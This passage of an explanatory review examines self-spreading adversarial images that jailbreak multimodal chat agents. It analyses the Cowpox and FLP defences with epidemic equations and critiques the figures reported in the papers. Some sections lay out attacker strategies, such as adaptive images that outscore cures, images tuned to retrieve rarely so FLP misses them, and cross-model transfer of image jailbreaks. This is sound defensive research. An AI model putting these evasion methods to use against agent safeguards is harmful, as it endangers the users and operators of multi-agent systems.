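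This method suits an infectious image that began as a useful photograph, because it restores much of the original content. Wu and colleagues made infectious versions of 200 pictures, turned each one into a cure, and compared agents' answers about the three versions. Answers about the infectious images shared almost no words with answers about the originals (BLEU scores of about 0.01), while answers about the cures scored between 0.82 and 0.87. One original showed people walking down a dirt road, some with backpacks. An agent looking at the cure also described people on a dirt road, but said some were on horses.

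If the infectious image has no useful content, the defended agent can build the cure from a harmless picture it has seen in earlier chats. It adjusts the picture to raise two scores, one for similarity to the plans of recently infected agents and one for similarity to the picture's own caption. The caption score keeps the picture useful, so a photo of a fishbowl still comes up when an agent plans to discuss fishbowls. The adjustment stops once the cure scores at least as high as the infectious image, so the cure's lead can be very small.

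### Mary recovers

Mary, the peppy mouse who became a carrier in round 2, is still infected in round 24. In that round, an agent called Kailie sends the infectious image again, and both write the harmful sentence. Mary's album now holds three copies of the image.

In round 25, Leanna sends Mary a cure image and asks about a fishbowl. Mary replies with a harmless description of colourful fish. In round 26, Mary becomes the questioner, and the retrieval module gives the cure a slightly higher score than the infectious image. Mary asks about the fishbowl, and Trevor, a snooty bird, answers that he is not particularly interested in it. Trevor now has the cure as well. (The album lists the new picture as a maple-leaf pond stone, so the fishbowl may be the model's misreading.)

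The cure leaves three infectious copies in Mary's album, although the module has stopped choosing them. She is therefore still a carrier by Gu and colleagues' definition. Those copies are older than the cure, so they will drop out of the album first. But if another infected agent questions Mary, a new copy will enter the album after the cure and remain there once the cure has dropped out. Mary could then be infected again, which is why Wu and colleagues call this immunity temporary.

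The cure works only while it is in an agent's album and outscores the infectious image. No agent learns anything, so the paper's lay summary is misleading when it says the cure can "train agents to recognize and resist" threats.

### A model with three groups

The condition β ≤ 2γ assumes that agents recover at a fixed rate. With a spreading cure, an agent's chance of recovery depends on how many others already hold the cure, so Wu and colleagues add a third group to the model. Let v be the share of agents that are infected, w the share cured, and s the share that are neither, so s + v + w = 1. A cured agent may still have infectious copies in its album, as Mary does.

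Four probabilities describe what a questioner's image does to the answerer:

- β: an infected questioner infects a clean answerer.
- δ: a cured questioner passes the cure to a clean answerer.
- ε: a cured questioner cures an infected answerer.
- η: an infected questioner reinfects a cured answerer.

Under random pairing, chats in which an infected agent questions a clean one involve a share vs/2 of the population as answerers, and the other pairings work the same way. Adding up the gains and losses gives

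dv/dt = ½ v [βs − (ε − η)w],

dw/dt = ½ w [δs + (ε − η)v].

The adversarial image and the cure image both spread to clean agents. When infected and cured agents meet, the cure gains agents at a net rate of ε − η.

Wu and colleagues state that the cure eventually eliminates the infection if ε is greater than η. A short proof goes as follows. Suppose that ε > η, that δ is above zero, and that at least one agent holds the cure. Let m be the smaller of δ and ε − η. Then

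δs + (ε − η)v ≥ m(s + v) = m(1 − w),

and therefore

dw/dt ≥ ½ m w(1 − w).

The right-hand side is the growth rate of a logistic curve that rises to 1. Since w grows at least that fast, it also tends to 1, and v, which can't exceed 1 − w, tends to zero. The argument works for any starting level of infection and any β. Ma and colleagues restate the result with the added requirement that ε exceed β, but the proof doesn't need it.

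In one place, the proposition in the paper gives the condition as ε ≥ η, which is wrong. If ε equals η, the equation for the infected share becomes

dv/dt = ½ βvs,

which is never negative, so the infected share can't fall. The two images simply divide up the remaining clean agents. If β and δ are equal, they do so in proportion to the shares they already have. A population with 40% infected and 4% cured would end up with about 91% infected and 9% cured. The proof in the paper's appendix does arrive at the strict inequality.

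If ε is less than η, the same reasoning shows that the infectious image takes over. Models of two diseases that compete for the same people show a similar pattern, known as "winner takes all". *Convergence of Bi-Virus Epidemic Models with Non-Linear Rates on Networks* (2022) explains that two such diseases on one network can coexist only in the rare case that they are equally strong.

### How long recovery takes

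Even when ε is well above η, the infection can still grow for some time. The infected share falls only when (ε − η)w is greater than βs, and at first there are many clean agents (s) and few cured ones (w). The table uses the round-by-round version of the equations, with illustrative values of β = δ = ε = 0.8 and η = 0.2. At the start, 30% of the agents are infected and 3% hold the cure.

| Rounds since the start | Neither | Infected | Cured |
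|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 29% | 61% | 10% |
| 7 | 9% | 70% | 20% |
| 12 | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| 17 | 0% | 15% | 84% |
| 22 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The infection more than doubles before it declines. If only 10% of the agents were infected at the start, with the same 3% cured, the peak would be 48% instead of 70%. An early cure therefore prevents a good deal of harm, although the condition ε > η does not account for timing.

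The size of the lead determines how quickly the cure spreads once nearly everyone else is infected. In that case s is close to zero, and the cured share follows a logistic curve. Going from 4 cured agents out of 128 to 124 takes

T = (4 ln 31)/(ε − η) ≈ 13.7/(ε − η)

rounds. With a lead of 0.6, this is 23 rounds. With a lead of 0.2, it is 69, longer than the main simulations lasted. A cure that only just satisfied the condition would be of little practical use.

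### What the proof assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that agents never lose either image. Wu and colleagues justify it by letting the chat history grow infinitely long. A long history would help the cure, because old harmful exchanges keep agents writing the kind of plan the cure matches. But agents lose images from their albums, so the albums would have to be infinitely long too.

Suppose instead that agents lose either image with a constant probability γ per round. This is a rough model, for the reasons given in the previous section, but it shows what can go wrong. With no infection left, the cured share settles at 1 − 2γ/δ, and the rest of the population is clean and vulnerable. A few infectious copies will then die out only if

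½(ε − η)(1 − 2γ/δ) > γ(β/δ − 1).

If the cure spreads among clean agents at least as well as the infectious image does (δ ≥ β), this holds whenever ε > η and the cure can sustain itself (δ > 2γ). But with β = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, half the population would lack the cure at any time, and ε would have to exceed η by more than 0.6 to keep the infection from returning.

A low δ is realistic because the cure is designed for plans shaped by harmful chats, and fewer agents have such chats in their history as the population recovers. Wu and colleagues assume that δ equals ε, which rules this problem out. However, defended agents can make new cures when the infectious image comes back, which would help contain a relapse, and the equations leave this out.

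The equations also assume a large population in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other agent. The cure can reach an isolated group only if some members of the group talk to cured agents. A group that the cure can't reach will often be safe from the infection too, because both images spread through the same chats. This may not be true if the two images use different channels, and *Convergence of Bi-Virus Epidemic Models with Non-Linear Rates on Networks* calls the outcome on two separate networks "much more complicated".

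The proof also assumes that ε > η, but the defended agent can only compute an image with a high retrieval score. Wu and colleagues assert without proof that ε exceeds η exactly when the cure's expected score is higher than the infectious image's. This is false in general, because the agent retrieves whichever image scores higher for each plan, regardless of their averages. Suppose the infectious image scores 0.22 on every plan, and the cure scores 0.30 on 40% of plans and 0.20 on the rest. The cure has the higher average, 0.24, but an agent with both images would still send the infectious one 60% of the time. A defender should therefore check how often the cure outscores the infectious image over many plans.

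### What happened in the simulations

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox with 128 agents over 64 rounds, the same set-up as their rerun of the undefended attack. Four of the agents, about 3%, were defended.

The table gives results for cures made from the infectious image. All but the last column refer to the current infection rate.

| Infectious image | No defence, round 50 | Cowpox, peak | Cowpox, round 32 | Cowpox, round 50 | Cowpox, infected at least once by round 32 |
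|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | 94% | 74% | 55% | 3% | 91% |
| Border 8 pixels wide | 99% | 76% | 63% | 2% | 91% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 | 97% | 55% | 51% | 3% | 84% |
| Every pixel, by up to 16 | 94% | 69% | 58% | 2% | 90% |

The infection rose and fell much as in the calculated example. Once the cure became common, the current rate for the six-pixel border dropped from 55% in round 32 to about 10% in round 38. In the three-group model, a fall that fast requires a lead of roughly 0.75 or more, so this cure must have outscored the infectious image in most of the albums that held both.

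Wu and colleagues conclude that Cowpox kept nearly 10% of the agents from ever being infected. That benefit is modest compared with the recovery. The defence mainly shortens the time agents spend producing harmful output. In most of the later reruns by Ma and colleagues, which began with four carriers, every agent was infected at some point.

Cures made from harmless pictures did nearly as well as cures made from the infectious image. They brought the current rate down to 10% one or two rounds later, and the peaks differed by at most three agents. Wu and colleagues consider the infectious image the better starting point because it already has a high retrieval score. Cures made from it did better in all four tests, but the difference is too small to matter much to a defender.

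They also checked whether the agents could still do useful work. In every round, they gave each agent a request from LLaVA-Bench, a standard set of questions about images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. Scores fell sharply during the attack and recovered as the cure spread. Without an attack, Cowpox barely changed the scores.

### How accurate the detector has to be

The detector in these experiments was the same LLaVA model that the agents used, prompted to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response was problematic. Wu and colleagues tested it on a mixture of harmful sentences from AdvBench and ordinary chats. With a single check, its accuracy was 84.7%, with 2.8% false alarms and 12.5% misses. When they ran three checks and counted any "yes" as a detection, accuracy rose to 89.1%, with 7.9% false alarms and 3.0% misses.

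The three percentages for each test add up to 100, so the error rates appear to be shares of all the answers tested. If so, the detector missed more than 12.5% of the harmful answers in a single check. If half the tested answers were harmful, it missed a quarter of the harmful answers.

Even so, Wu and colleagues argue that Cowpox can work with a mediocre detector. During an outbreak, a defended agent encounters the infectious image repeatedly, and one detection is enough to start a cure. False alarms matter little because so few agents run the detector. A false alarm produces an unnecessary cure that may spread, but the GPT-4o scores without an attack suggest this does little damage.

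Repeated checks help less if the detector makes the same mistake each time. The attacker's sentence never changes, so if the detector classifies it as harmless, it could get through repeatedly. Cowpox reduces this risk by picking the wording of the check at random from a pool. A specialised safety model would probably do better, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but any detector of this kind relies on harmful output, so it would miss an image that spread through the albums without yet making the agents write anything objectionable.

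### Why more defended agents help

A defended agent can't make a cure until the infectious image reaches it. In a randomly mixing population, every clean agent is equally likely to be infected next. So if k of the N agents are defended and the attack starts in an undefended one, the first defended agent to receive the image is, on average, number N/(k + 1) in the order of new infections.

With 4 defended agents out of 128, the image first reaches a defended agent at about the 26th infection on average, so a fifth of the population already has it before anyone starts to make a cure, even if the detector works the first time. With only one defended agent, the average is 64 infections, or half the population, and with 16 it is seven or eight.

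The simulations fit this pattern. As Wu and colleagues raised the number of defended agents from 1 to 16, the peak of the current infection rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40% and came earlier. When they started the attack with up to 16 infected agents instead of one, the outbreak began sooner, but its peak hardly changed.

When the number of defended agents stayed at four, increasing the population from 128 to 512 made the infection peak later and higher. By the formula, the first defended agent still meets the image when about a fifth of the population has it, but a single cure then has to catch up with about 100 infected agents instead of 26.

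In a population of a million, four defended agents would typically start the cure after 200,000 infections. They could still restore the population eventually, because with a lead of 0.6, each tenfold increase in population adds only about nine rounds to the recovery. But almost every agent would be infected first. If 3% of the million were defended, the first of them would meet the image after only about 30 infections. To prevent harm and not just clean up afterwards, the number of defended agents therefore has to grow in proportion to the population.

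### Shorter albums and longer histories

Wu and colleagues also varied the albums from 5 to 15 pictures. With shorter albums, the infection had a lower peak, but more agents were infected at some point. They explain that a short album drops both the adversarial image and the cure sooner, so infected agents recover faster, but cured agents lose their protection and can be infected again. The assumption that agents never forget the cure therefore fails, and this affects the results.

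The cure was more effective when agents had longer chat histories. With histories of seven exchanges instead of three, the infection peaked lower and ended closer to zero. A harmful exchange stays in a longer history for more rounds, and the cure was made to match the plans that agents write when their histories contain such an exchange. This supports the concern about δ, since it implies that agents with no harmful text in their histories are less likely to pass the cure on.

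### Ten infectious images, and an attacker who knows about the cure

A real attacker might release several images. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack with ten different infectious images, each starting in random agents. They also changed the retrieval rule so that the module chose at random among the three highest-scoring pictures, with different probabilities. They publish the resulting curves without discussing them, so the test adds little to their argument.

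The changed rule makes it harder, in principle, for a cure to work. Under the usual rule, an agent with a cure that always scores highest never sends the infectious image. If the module sometimes returns the second- or third-ranked image, a cured agent can still pass on the infectious image until that image drops out of the album.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how Cowpox works. The attacker controls some agents, so they can copy the cure from an album. They start from that copy and compute a new image meant to outscore the cure and restore the harmful output. The researchers released this image in round 65 of a 128-round simulation, when the first outbreak was over.

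The infection returned, but its second peak was much lower than the first. Wu and colleagues infer that some agents were also immune to the new image. Their explanation is that the cure's retrieval score is already so high that an attacker struggles to exceed it while also making the model write the harmful sentence.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one adaptive image released once into a population full of cures. An attacker could release another after each new cure, or choose harmful output that the detector tends to miss. The second outbreak also shows that an attacker can at least sometimes outscore an existing cure.

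### Does a cure always exist?

Wu and colleagues argue that a defender can find a cure for any infectious image. The attacker's image must both get a high retrieval score and produce the harmful sentence, while the defender's image mainly needs the high score. The attacker therefore has fewer images to choose from, so the defender's best possible score must be at least as high as the attacker's.

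Their proposition is that for every infectious image there is an image that scores at least as high. Taken literally, this is trivially true, because the infectious image itself meets this condition. A useful cure has to be harmless and score strictly higher. Comparing the two problems doesn't guarantee that one exists, because the attacker's image might already have the highest possible score, and the defender's simplified problem doesn't require the result to be harmless.

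If an attacker built the ideal image for retrieval, whose vector points in the direction of the plans' average, no cure could outscore it on every plan. Such a cure would need a higher average similarity to the plans, and the ideal image already has the highest possible average. Any cure would therefore score lower on some plans or tie with the infectious image on all of them.

Real infectious images probably fall well short of this ideal, because the attacker also has to make them produce the harmful sentence and limit the changes to the picture. The defender can also target different plans, those of recently infected agents, for which the attacker's image may not be the best possible. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that defenders can usually find a cure, and the experiments support this. It doesn't guarantee a cure against every attacker, and it doesn't address whether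 the defender will find one in time.

### Limits that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

The defended agents tend to choose only one or two cures, so the same few pictures spread through the population and conversations become repetitive. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, switching off retrieval in the defended agents for a while and having them make cures from a different picture each time.

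Cowpox also can't bring back pictures that the infection has pushed out of the albums. When Mary recovered, her album of ten pictures contained three infectious copies, three copies of the same snow figure, and only four other pictures, one of which was the cure. A defended agent can keep backups of its own pictures, but the other agents have no backups.

Finally, Wu and colleagues tested the attack and the defence in only one environment. They expect Cowpox to work wherever the attack does, since both rely on almost the same mechanism. That is plausible for the spread of the cure, which needs only what the infectious image also needs. It is less certain for detection, which depends on recognising harmful output. In a system with different tasks, this could be much harder than spotting a violent sentence in a chat about fishbowls.

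## Can agents remove the image themselves?

An agent can usually detect the infectious image by holding trial conversations with itself, and then delete it. When Ma and colleagues gave this defence to all 128 agents in a simulation, at most seven ever produced the harmful output. With Cowpox, nearly all did at some point.

The defence, released in May 2026, is called Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP). It exploits Gu and colleagues' first condition for a perfect image, which is that the module retrieves it whatever the agent's plan. Ordinary pictures aren't retrieved for every plan, so if an agent makes several quite different plans and gets the same picture every time, its album probably contains an infectious image.

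### Trial conversations

Before an agent chats with anyone, its software runs two trial conversations. It picks four personas, each with a name, a gender and some personality traits, and pairs them up. In each pair, one persona writes a plan, retrieves a picture from the agent's real album and asks a question about it, and the other answers. These conversations stay inside the agent, so they can't spread the adversarial image.

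Suppose one persona likes gardening and plans to pick a terrarium, while another likes exercise and plans to pick a barbell. A clean album returns those two images, and the conversations have little in common. If the album contains the infectious image, it returns that image for both plans, and both conversations consist of the attacker's sentence.

FLP measures this sameness with two numbers. Retrieval entropy describes how varied the retrieved pictures are:

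E = −Σ P(I) log P(I),

where P(I) is the share of trial conversations that retrieved picture I, and the sum runs over all the pictures retrieved. Take an agent that holds four trial conversations. If they retrieve four different pictures, each has a share of 1/4, and E = log 4, or about 1.39. If two of them retrieve a toaster and the others a cushion and a fountain, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and E is about 1.04. If all four retrieve the same picture, E is zero.

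Semantic diversity measures how varied the text is. The software converts each conversation into a vector, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, and subtracts the average from 1. Three conversations with pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a semantic diversity of 0.7, while conversations that all repeat one sentence score zero.

FLP treats an agent as infected only if both its image entropy and its text measure are unusually low compared with those of agents in a clean population. With the default four personas, there are only two conversations to compare, so the entropy is zero if the pictures match and log 2 if they differ. Two random picks from an album of ten match 10% of the time, which is close to the 12% of clean agents that Ma and colleagues wrongly flagged using entropy alone. Adding the text measure cut these false alarms to about 7%.

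An agent's personas have to differ. When they were all identical, FLP caught only 23% of carriers and flagged 19% of clean agents. With two personas, there is only one pair and nothing to compare it with, and FLP flagged carriers and clean agents equally often, at 7.5% each. Equal rates provide no information about which agents are carriers, although Ma and colleagues describe this setting as too strict. With eight personas, FLP caught 99.6% of carriers, with 5.5% false alarms.

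### Deleting the image

A positive test means the album probably contains an infectious image, but it doesn't identify which picture it is. FLP estimates how long ago the image arrived by comparing the average text of this round's trial conversations with the previous round's. A sudden change suggests the image has just arrived. Because new pictures go to the end of the album, FLP then deletes the latest picture, along with the latest exchange in the chat history.

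If the text has hardly changed, the image has probably been there for some time, and FLP searches for it by repeatedly halving the album. It splits ten pictures into two groups of five and runs new trial conversations with each group. FLP keeps any group that passes and splits any group that fails, then tests the smaller groups in the same way. When a failing group has three pictures or fewer, FLP deletes the whole group.

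Ma and colleagues tested the repairs on 1,000 agents, of which 40% had two infectious images, 40% had one and 20% had none. FLP removed 97.7% of the infectious images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of each suspect album removed only 51.7% of the infectious images, about as many as deleting a random half would.

Most of the harmless pictures that FLP lost were probably in the same small group as an infectious one. By calculation, a flawless search that always ended with groups of two or three would keep about 80% of the harmless pictures in this experiment. Searching down to single pictures would save more in principle, but the entropy test becomes useless on such small groups, because an album of one picture always has an entropy of zero.

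### How well the defence worked

The main simulations ran for 64 rounds with 128 agents, four of which started with the infectious image. The table combines their results with a separate detection test on 800 agents.

| Infectious image | Carriers detected | Clean agents flagged | Agents ever infected, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border 6 pixels wide | 95.6% | 6.7% | 7 |
| Border 8 pixels wide | 92.4% | 6.7% | 4 |
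| Border 10 pixels wide | 99.1% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Border 12 pixels wide | 99.6% | 6.5% | 0 |
| Every pixel, by up to 4 | 99.6% | 5.7% | 0 |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 | 88.4% | 6.3% | 2 |
| Every pixel, by up to 16 | 90.7% | 7.1% | 0 |
| Every pixel, by up to 32 | 100% | 6.3% | 0 |

The paper's worst result, 5.47%, is seven agents out of 128. In the runs that scored zero, FLP found and deleted all four copies of the image before the first chat, so the image never had a chance to spread. Those runs show only that FLP can clean four albums, and they involved some luck, because if FLP detects 90.7% of carriers, it will miss at least one of four about a third of the time.

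Runs with more initial carriers are a better test of whether FLP can contain an outbreak. With up to 32 of the 128 agents carrying the image at the start, the infection rate rose briefly and returned to zero within two or three rounds. The theory predicts this, because removing the image from half the carriers each round is enough to end an infection, and FLP catches about nine in ten.

Ma and colleagues say that 70% of the 800 agents in their detection test carried the image, but their precision and accuracy figures are only possible if about 30% did. The share of carriers doesn't affect the detection and false-alarm rates in the table, but it does affect how often a flag is correct. In the test, about 86% of the flagged agents were carriers. If only 1% of a population carried the image, about one flagged agent in eight would be a carrier.

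In a population with no infection, a false-alarm rate of 6.5% per round means the average agent would be flagged about four times in 64 rounds and could lose harmless pictures each time.

The detection rates also can't be right as reported. The text measure alone caught 91% of carriers and the two measures together caught 95%, but FLP flags an agent only when both measures are low, so adding the entropy measure can't increase the number of carriers it catches. The thresholds or the test runs must have differed.

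### Who has to run it, and at what cost

Cowpox restored a population with only 3% of the agents defended, but FLP cleans only the agents that run it. Suppose some agents don't run it, and those that do always delete the image before passing it on. An undefended carrier with an album of ten images asks roughly ten questions before a perfect image drops out of the album, so the infection can keep growing if more than one in ten of the agents the carrier questions are also undefended. By this calculation, at least 90% of the population would have to run FLP to prevent this.

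In the simulations, FLP also cleans the agents where the attack begins. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the first agent, so the attacker could switch off the check there and that agent would keep sending the image. A defended agent that receives the image can write the harmful sentence in the same chat, because FLP examines only pictures already in the agent's album.

One such agent among 128 would cause about 22% of the others to output the harmful sentence over 64 rounds, and four would cause about 64% to do so, even if every recipient deleted the image immediately afterwards. FLP would still prevent a mass outbreak, because four attackers would affect only about two recipients per round. But the very low cumulative rates in the paper depend on the attacker's own agents cooperating with the defence.

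The trial conversations also take time. Ma and colleagues report that four personas double the running time and eight quadruple it, but the baseline is FLP with one persona, not agents without a defence. A real chat between two agents requires three pieces of text. Two trial conversations require at least six for each agent, so the pair must generate at least twelve extra pieces, four times what the chat itself needs. Agents could run the trials while idle, as Ma and colleagues suggest, and FLP, unlike Cowpox, needs no training or image computation.

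### Does a spreading cure make conversations monotonous?

Ma and colleagues object mainly that Cowpox replaces one dominant picture with another. Agents stop writing the harmful sentence, but many keep retrieving the cure. This follows from Cowpox's equations, in which the share of agents holding the cure rises to 100%. If the cure outscored every other picture for every plan, all the agents would end up discussing it. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that conversations might become repetitive, and Ma and colleagues measured how repetitive they became.

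The table shows the entropy of the pictures retrieved across the whole population in each round, summed over 64 rounds and divided by the total for a population that was never attacked. The adversarial image had colour changes of up to 16.

| Model | Attack without defence | Cowpox | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 27% | 42% | 100% |
| InternVL2 8B | 14% | 18% | 54% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 64% | 61% | 100% |
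| Qwen2-VL 7B | 33% | 34% | 96% |

The loss of variety under Cowpox is large. On three of the four models, its variety score was within four percentage points of the undefended attack. With other infectious images on LLaVA, Cowpox retained 41% to 60% of the variety. In two of those runs, the variety of pictures had begun to recover, with a higher score after 64 rounds than after 32.

The text of the conversations was less affected. Another measure tracks how much the conversations in a round differ from one another. For the LLaVA run in the table, it averaged 0.56 under Cowpox, compared with 0.51 in the clean population. Agents were choosing from fewer pictures but still saying varied things about them. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the agents' answers to unrelated requests recovered after the cure spread. Whether the smaller choice of pictures matters depends on the task, and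 it could be serious for agents that need to find a particular picture.

FLP doesn't always preserve diversity either. On InternVL2, the population lost nearly half its retrieval entropy under FLP, even though no agent was ever infected. One possible cause is that agents deleted harmless pictures after false alarms. The loss contradicts Ma and colleagues' description of FLP as preserving diversity consistently across models.

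Some of the diversity data for LLaVA also look like a copying error. The figures for the 12-pixel border are identical to those for the 6-pixel border at every round and for every method, although the infection rates for the two images differ.

### Why Cowpox did better in one rerun and worse in others

Ma and colleagues also reran Cowpox on four models, using an infectious image with colour changes of up to 16.

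| Model | Peak current infection rate | Current rate at round 24 | Infected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 40.6% | 7.0% | 94.5% |
| InternVL2 8B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 74.2% | 53.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82.8% | 67.1% | 100% |

On LLaVA, Cowpox did better here than in its own paper, where Wu and colleagues reported a peak of about 70% for the same type of image. Chance could account for much of the difference, because the cure can start spreading much sooner if one of the four defended agents meets the infectious image early. In one run in ten, the first such meeting happens by about the third infection, and in another one in ten, only after about the 56th.

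The attack also spread faster in the rerun. Without a defence, it infected 85% of the LLaVA agents at least once within 11 rounds, compared with 18 to 24 rounds in Wu and colleagues' tests. The rerun started with four carriers instead of one, which accounts for three or four rounds of the difference. The rest probably comes from a stronger image or less varied conversations. A faster attack infects more agents while the cure is still rare, which may have raised the peaks on the other models.

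The cure method might also have contributed to the poor result on Qwen2-VL. A defended agent has to recognise harmful output before it makes a cure, and the cure has to match the plans that the particular model writes. Either step may work less well on a model that Wu and colleagues didn't design the method for.

Apart from the peak, Ma and colleagues report current infection rates from the rerun only up to round 24. That is early for judging Cowpox, since most of the recovery in Wu and colleagues' simulations came after round 32. Infections in the rerun were already falling on every model by round 24, and Ma and colleagues write that the current rate under Cowpox later drops to zero. The comparison shows that FLP prevents many more infections than Cowpox, but not that Cowpox fails to end them.

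All 19 infection figures for InternVL2 are identical to those for InstructBLIP, both for Cowpox and for the undefended attack, including the rounds when the attack passed each threshold. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same numbers. Their diversity scores do differ, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied one model's infection results into the other's rows. If so, the table gives infection results for three models, not four.

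Ma and colleagues also say that ε must exceed β, which is stricter than Cowpox's equations require. Under those equations, a cure with ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1 would eventually defeat an image with β = 0.8.

### Could an attacker make the image less conspicuous?

Ma and colleagues argue that FLP is hard to evade because an infectious image has to produce the same result in every conversation, and FLP is designed to detect that repetition. They didn't test this against an attacker who knows about FLP and designs the image to evade it.

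An image could evade the check if the module retrieved it only some of the time. If the module retrieves the image with probability β, independently in each trial conversation, both default trials return it with probability β². An image with β = 0.9 would produce a match 81% of the time, but one with β = 0.25 would do so only about 6% of the time.

Such an image would spread much more slowly. By a rough calculation, the attacker's best β is about 0.25 with albums of ten and a check in every round, assuming FLP deletes the image whenever both trials retrieve it. Each carrier would then create about 1.4 new ones before losing the image, and the number of carriers would grow by about 4% per round. At that rate, going from one carrier to a million would take roughly 350 rounds, ten times as long as a perfect image would take without a defence. Many such attacks would die out by chance, and few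 carriers would produce harmful output in any given round. A defender could slow the image further by running more trials.

The text measure is a weaker point, because FLP needs both numbers to be low to detect an infection. An attacker could keep retrieval near 100% and make the agents' replies more varied. The failed runs with narrow borders suggest that this would not reduce the spread. Varied conversations about a single picture may still be similar enough for FLP to detect, but this would need testing.

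An image can also do harm without making agents repeat one sentence, the kind of uniform output that FLP relies on. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes altered images that plant false information in a single agent's memory. The attack doesn't spread between agents. With one altered image, it succeeded between 36% and 45% of the time across four memory systems. On one of those systems, using five images instead of one cut the success rate from 43% to 23% in one condition, although the agent still retrieved the images about 75% of the time.

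Cowpox's cure is also an image that agents retrieve repeatedly while holding normal conversations. If an attacker can make an infectious image that FLP can't distinguish from a cure, a defender who runs both methods must choose between a strict check that would delete the cures and a lenient one that might let the infectious image through.

### Repairing a memory instead of deleting it

Other defences from 2026 deal with text, but some address problems that FLP leaves open. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *INFA-Guard* that many safeguards only separate attackers from harmless agents. Their method treats agents converted by an attacker as a third group that needs its own response. FLP does this too, since it repairs a carrier without excluding it from the population.

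*SAIGuard* (2026) intervenes earlier. It predicts how a message would affect the receiving agent and the rest of the group, then cleans or rewrites suspicious messages before they arrive. Across four kinds of attack on text agents, it cut the average success rate from about 35% to 5%. A defended agent can still write the harmful sentence before it deletes the image, and a similar check on incoming pictures would prevent that.

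To avoid losing useful memories, *DriftGuard* (2026) scores each stored text for risk and has a language model rewrite the dangerous ones, removing malicious instructions but keeping harmless facts. The closest equivalent for images is Cowpox's method of turning an infectious picture back into a usable one. An agent could in principle use FLP's search to find suspect pictures and Cowpox's method to repair them, while keeping the harmless pictures next to them.

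Repairing an agent's memory remains difficult even when the malicious content is text. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows such content from when an agent stores it, through its later effects, to attempts to remove it selectively. Every combination of agent software and language model it tested was vulnerable to attacks on memory.

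## Would the attack work on different models and in real deployments?

An infectious image works on the models the attacker computed it for, sometimes several at once. Making one that works on other models is harder, though by October 2026 researchers could transfer ordinary image jailbreaks to commercial models with moderate success. For the attack to spread in a real deployment, agents would also have to forward, store and retrieve images much as the simulated ones do. Researchers have hijacked computer-using agents with altered images, but have only suggested that such images might spread.

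### Populations that mix models

Gu and colleagues built one population of 256 agents in which half ran LLaVA-1.5 7B and half ran InstructBLIP 7B. Nearly all the agents in both halves produced the harmful output by the end. The researchers had used both models to compute the image, so the experiment shows that one image can jailbreak two models. It doesn't show that an image made for LLaVA alone would work on InstructBLIP. All the agents also used CLIP for retrieval, so the image had to work against only one retrieval model.

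Wu and colleagues also varied the retrieval. Each agent in their mixed population received one of the same two models at random, and one of two encoders, CLIP or DINO V2. The infectious image was less effective in this population, while the cure worked almost as well as before. They explain that a cure only has to score well in retrieval, so computing it involves fewer models. They changed the models and the encoders together, so the test can't separate their effects on the infection.

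The image could still pass through agents that ran different models if they shared an encoder and their plans were worded similarly enough, because retrieval alone decides which picture a questioner sends. Only the agents with vulnerable models would write the harmful sentence.

The image would spread more slowly if agents used different encoders. Suppose half the agents use an encoder that always retrieves the image and the other half use one that never does. Only carriers in the first half pass the image on, and half of the agents they send it to can't pass it any further. The number of carriers that can spread the image then grows by a quarter per round instead of a half. Ignoring lost copies, a millionfold increase takes about 62 rounds instead of 34.

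That is slower but still fast. An outbreak among agents with albums of ten can grow as long as more than a tenth of them use the vulnerable encoder, by the same calculation as for FLP, so a population would need many different encoders for variety alone to protect it.

### From one model to another

An attacker can't compute an adversarial image directly on a model whose parameters are secret. The image would have to transfer, which means working on a model that wasn't used to compute it.

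In 2024 the evidence suggested that an adversarial image made for one model hardly ever worked on another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They computed images that made a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to rate the answers. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on the others, even when two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images computed on eight models together jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

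The exceptions were closely related models. Four of the models started from identical components and differed only in how much extra data their developers trained them on. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. When Schaeffer and colleagues computed an image on eight models closely related to a target, it usually worked almost as well on the target as on the eight.

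Even on the same model, an image worked less well after further training. The researchers computed an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% with no attack. A routine update might therefore disable an infectious image, and the attacker would then need the new parameters to compute another.

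Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image has too many adjustable values. Theirs had nearly 800,000, so the search could easily find a solution specific to one model. If they are right, the freedom that lets one image serve several purposes on a known model also makes it less likely to work on an unknown one. They tried hard to find transferable images and mostly failed, but they did not conclude that none exist.

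A year later, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in *MIP against Agent*. They computed one image for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, and it worked on them at least nine times in ten. It failed on a fourth version, the larger model before instruction training, even though they had computed it for the instruction-trained version of that model.

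Attacking three models together also took nearly four times as many steps as attacking one, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacking eight took no longer than attacking one. The tasks were different, so how long it takes to attack a mixed population probably depends on what the attacker wants the models to write.

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *JPRO*, also described images computed with access to a model's internals as specific to that model. Their own attack needs no such access and succeeded more than 60% of the time on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. It generates new pictures and questions in response to the target's replies, over as many as seven turns, so an agent that forwarded one picture would not forward the rest of the attack.

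### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

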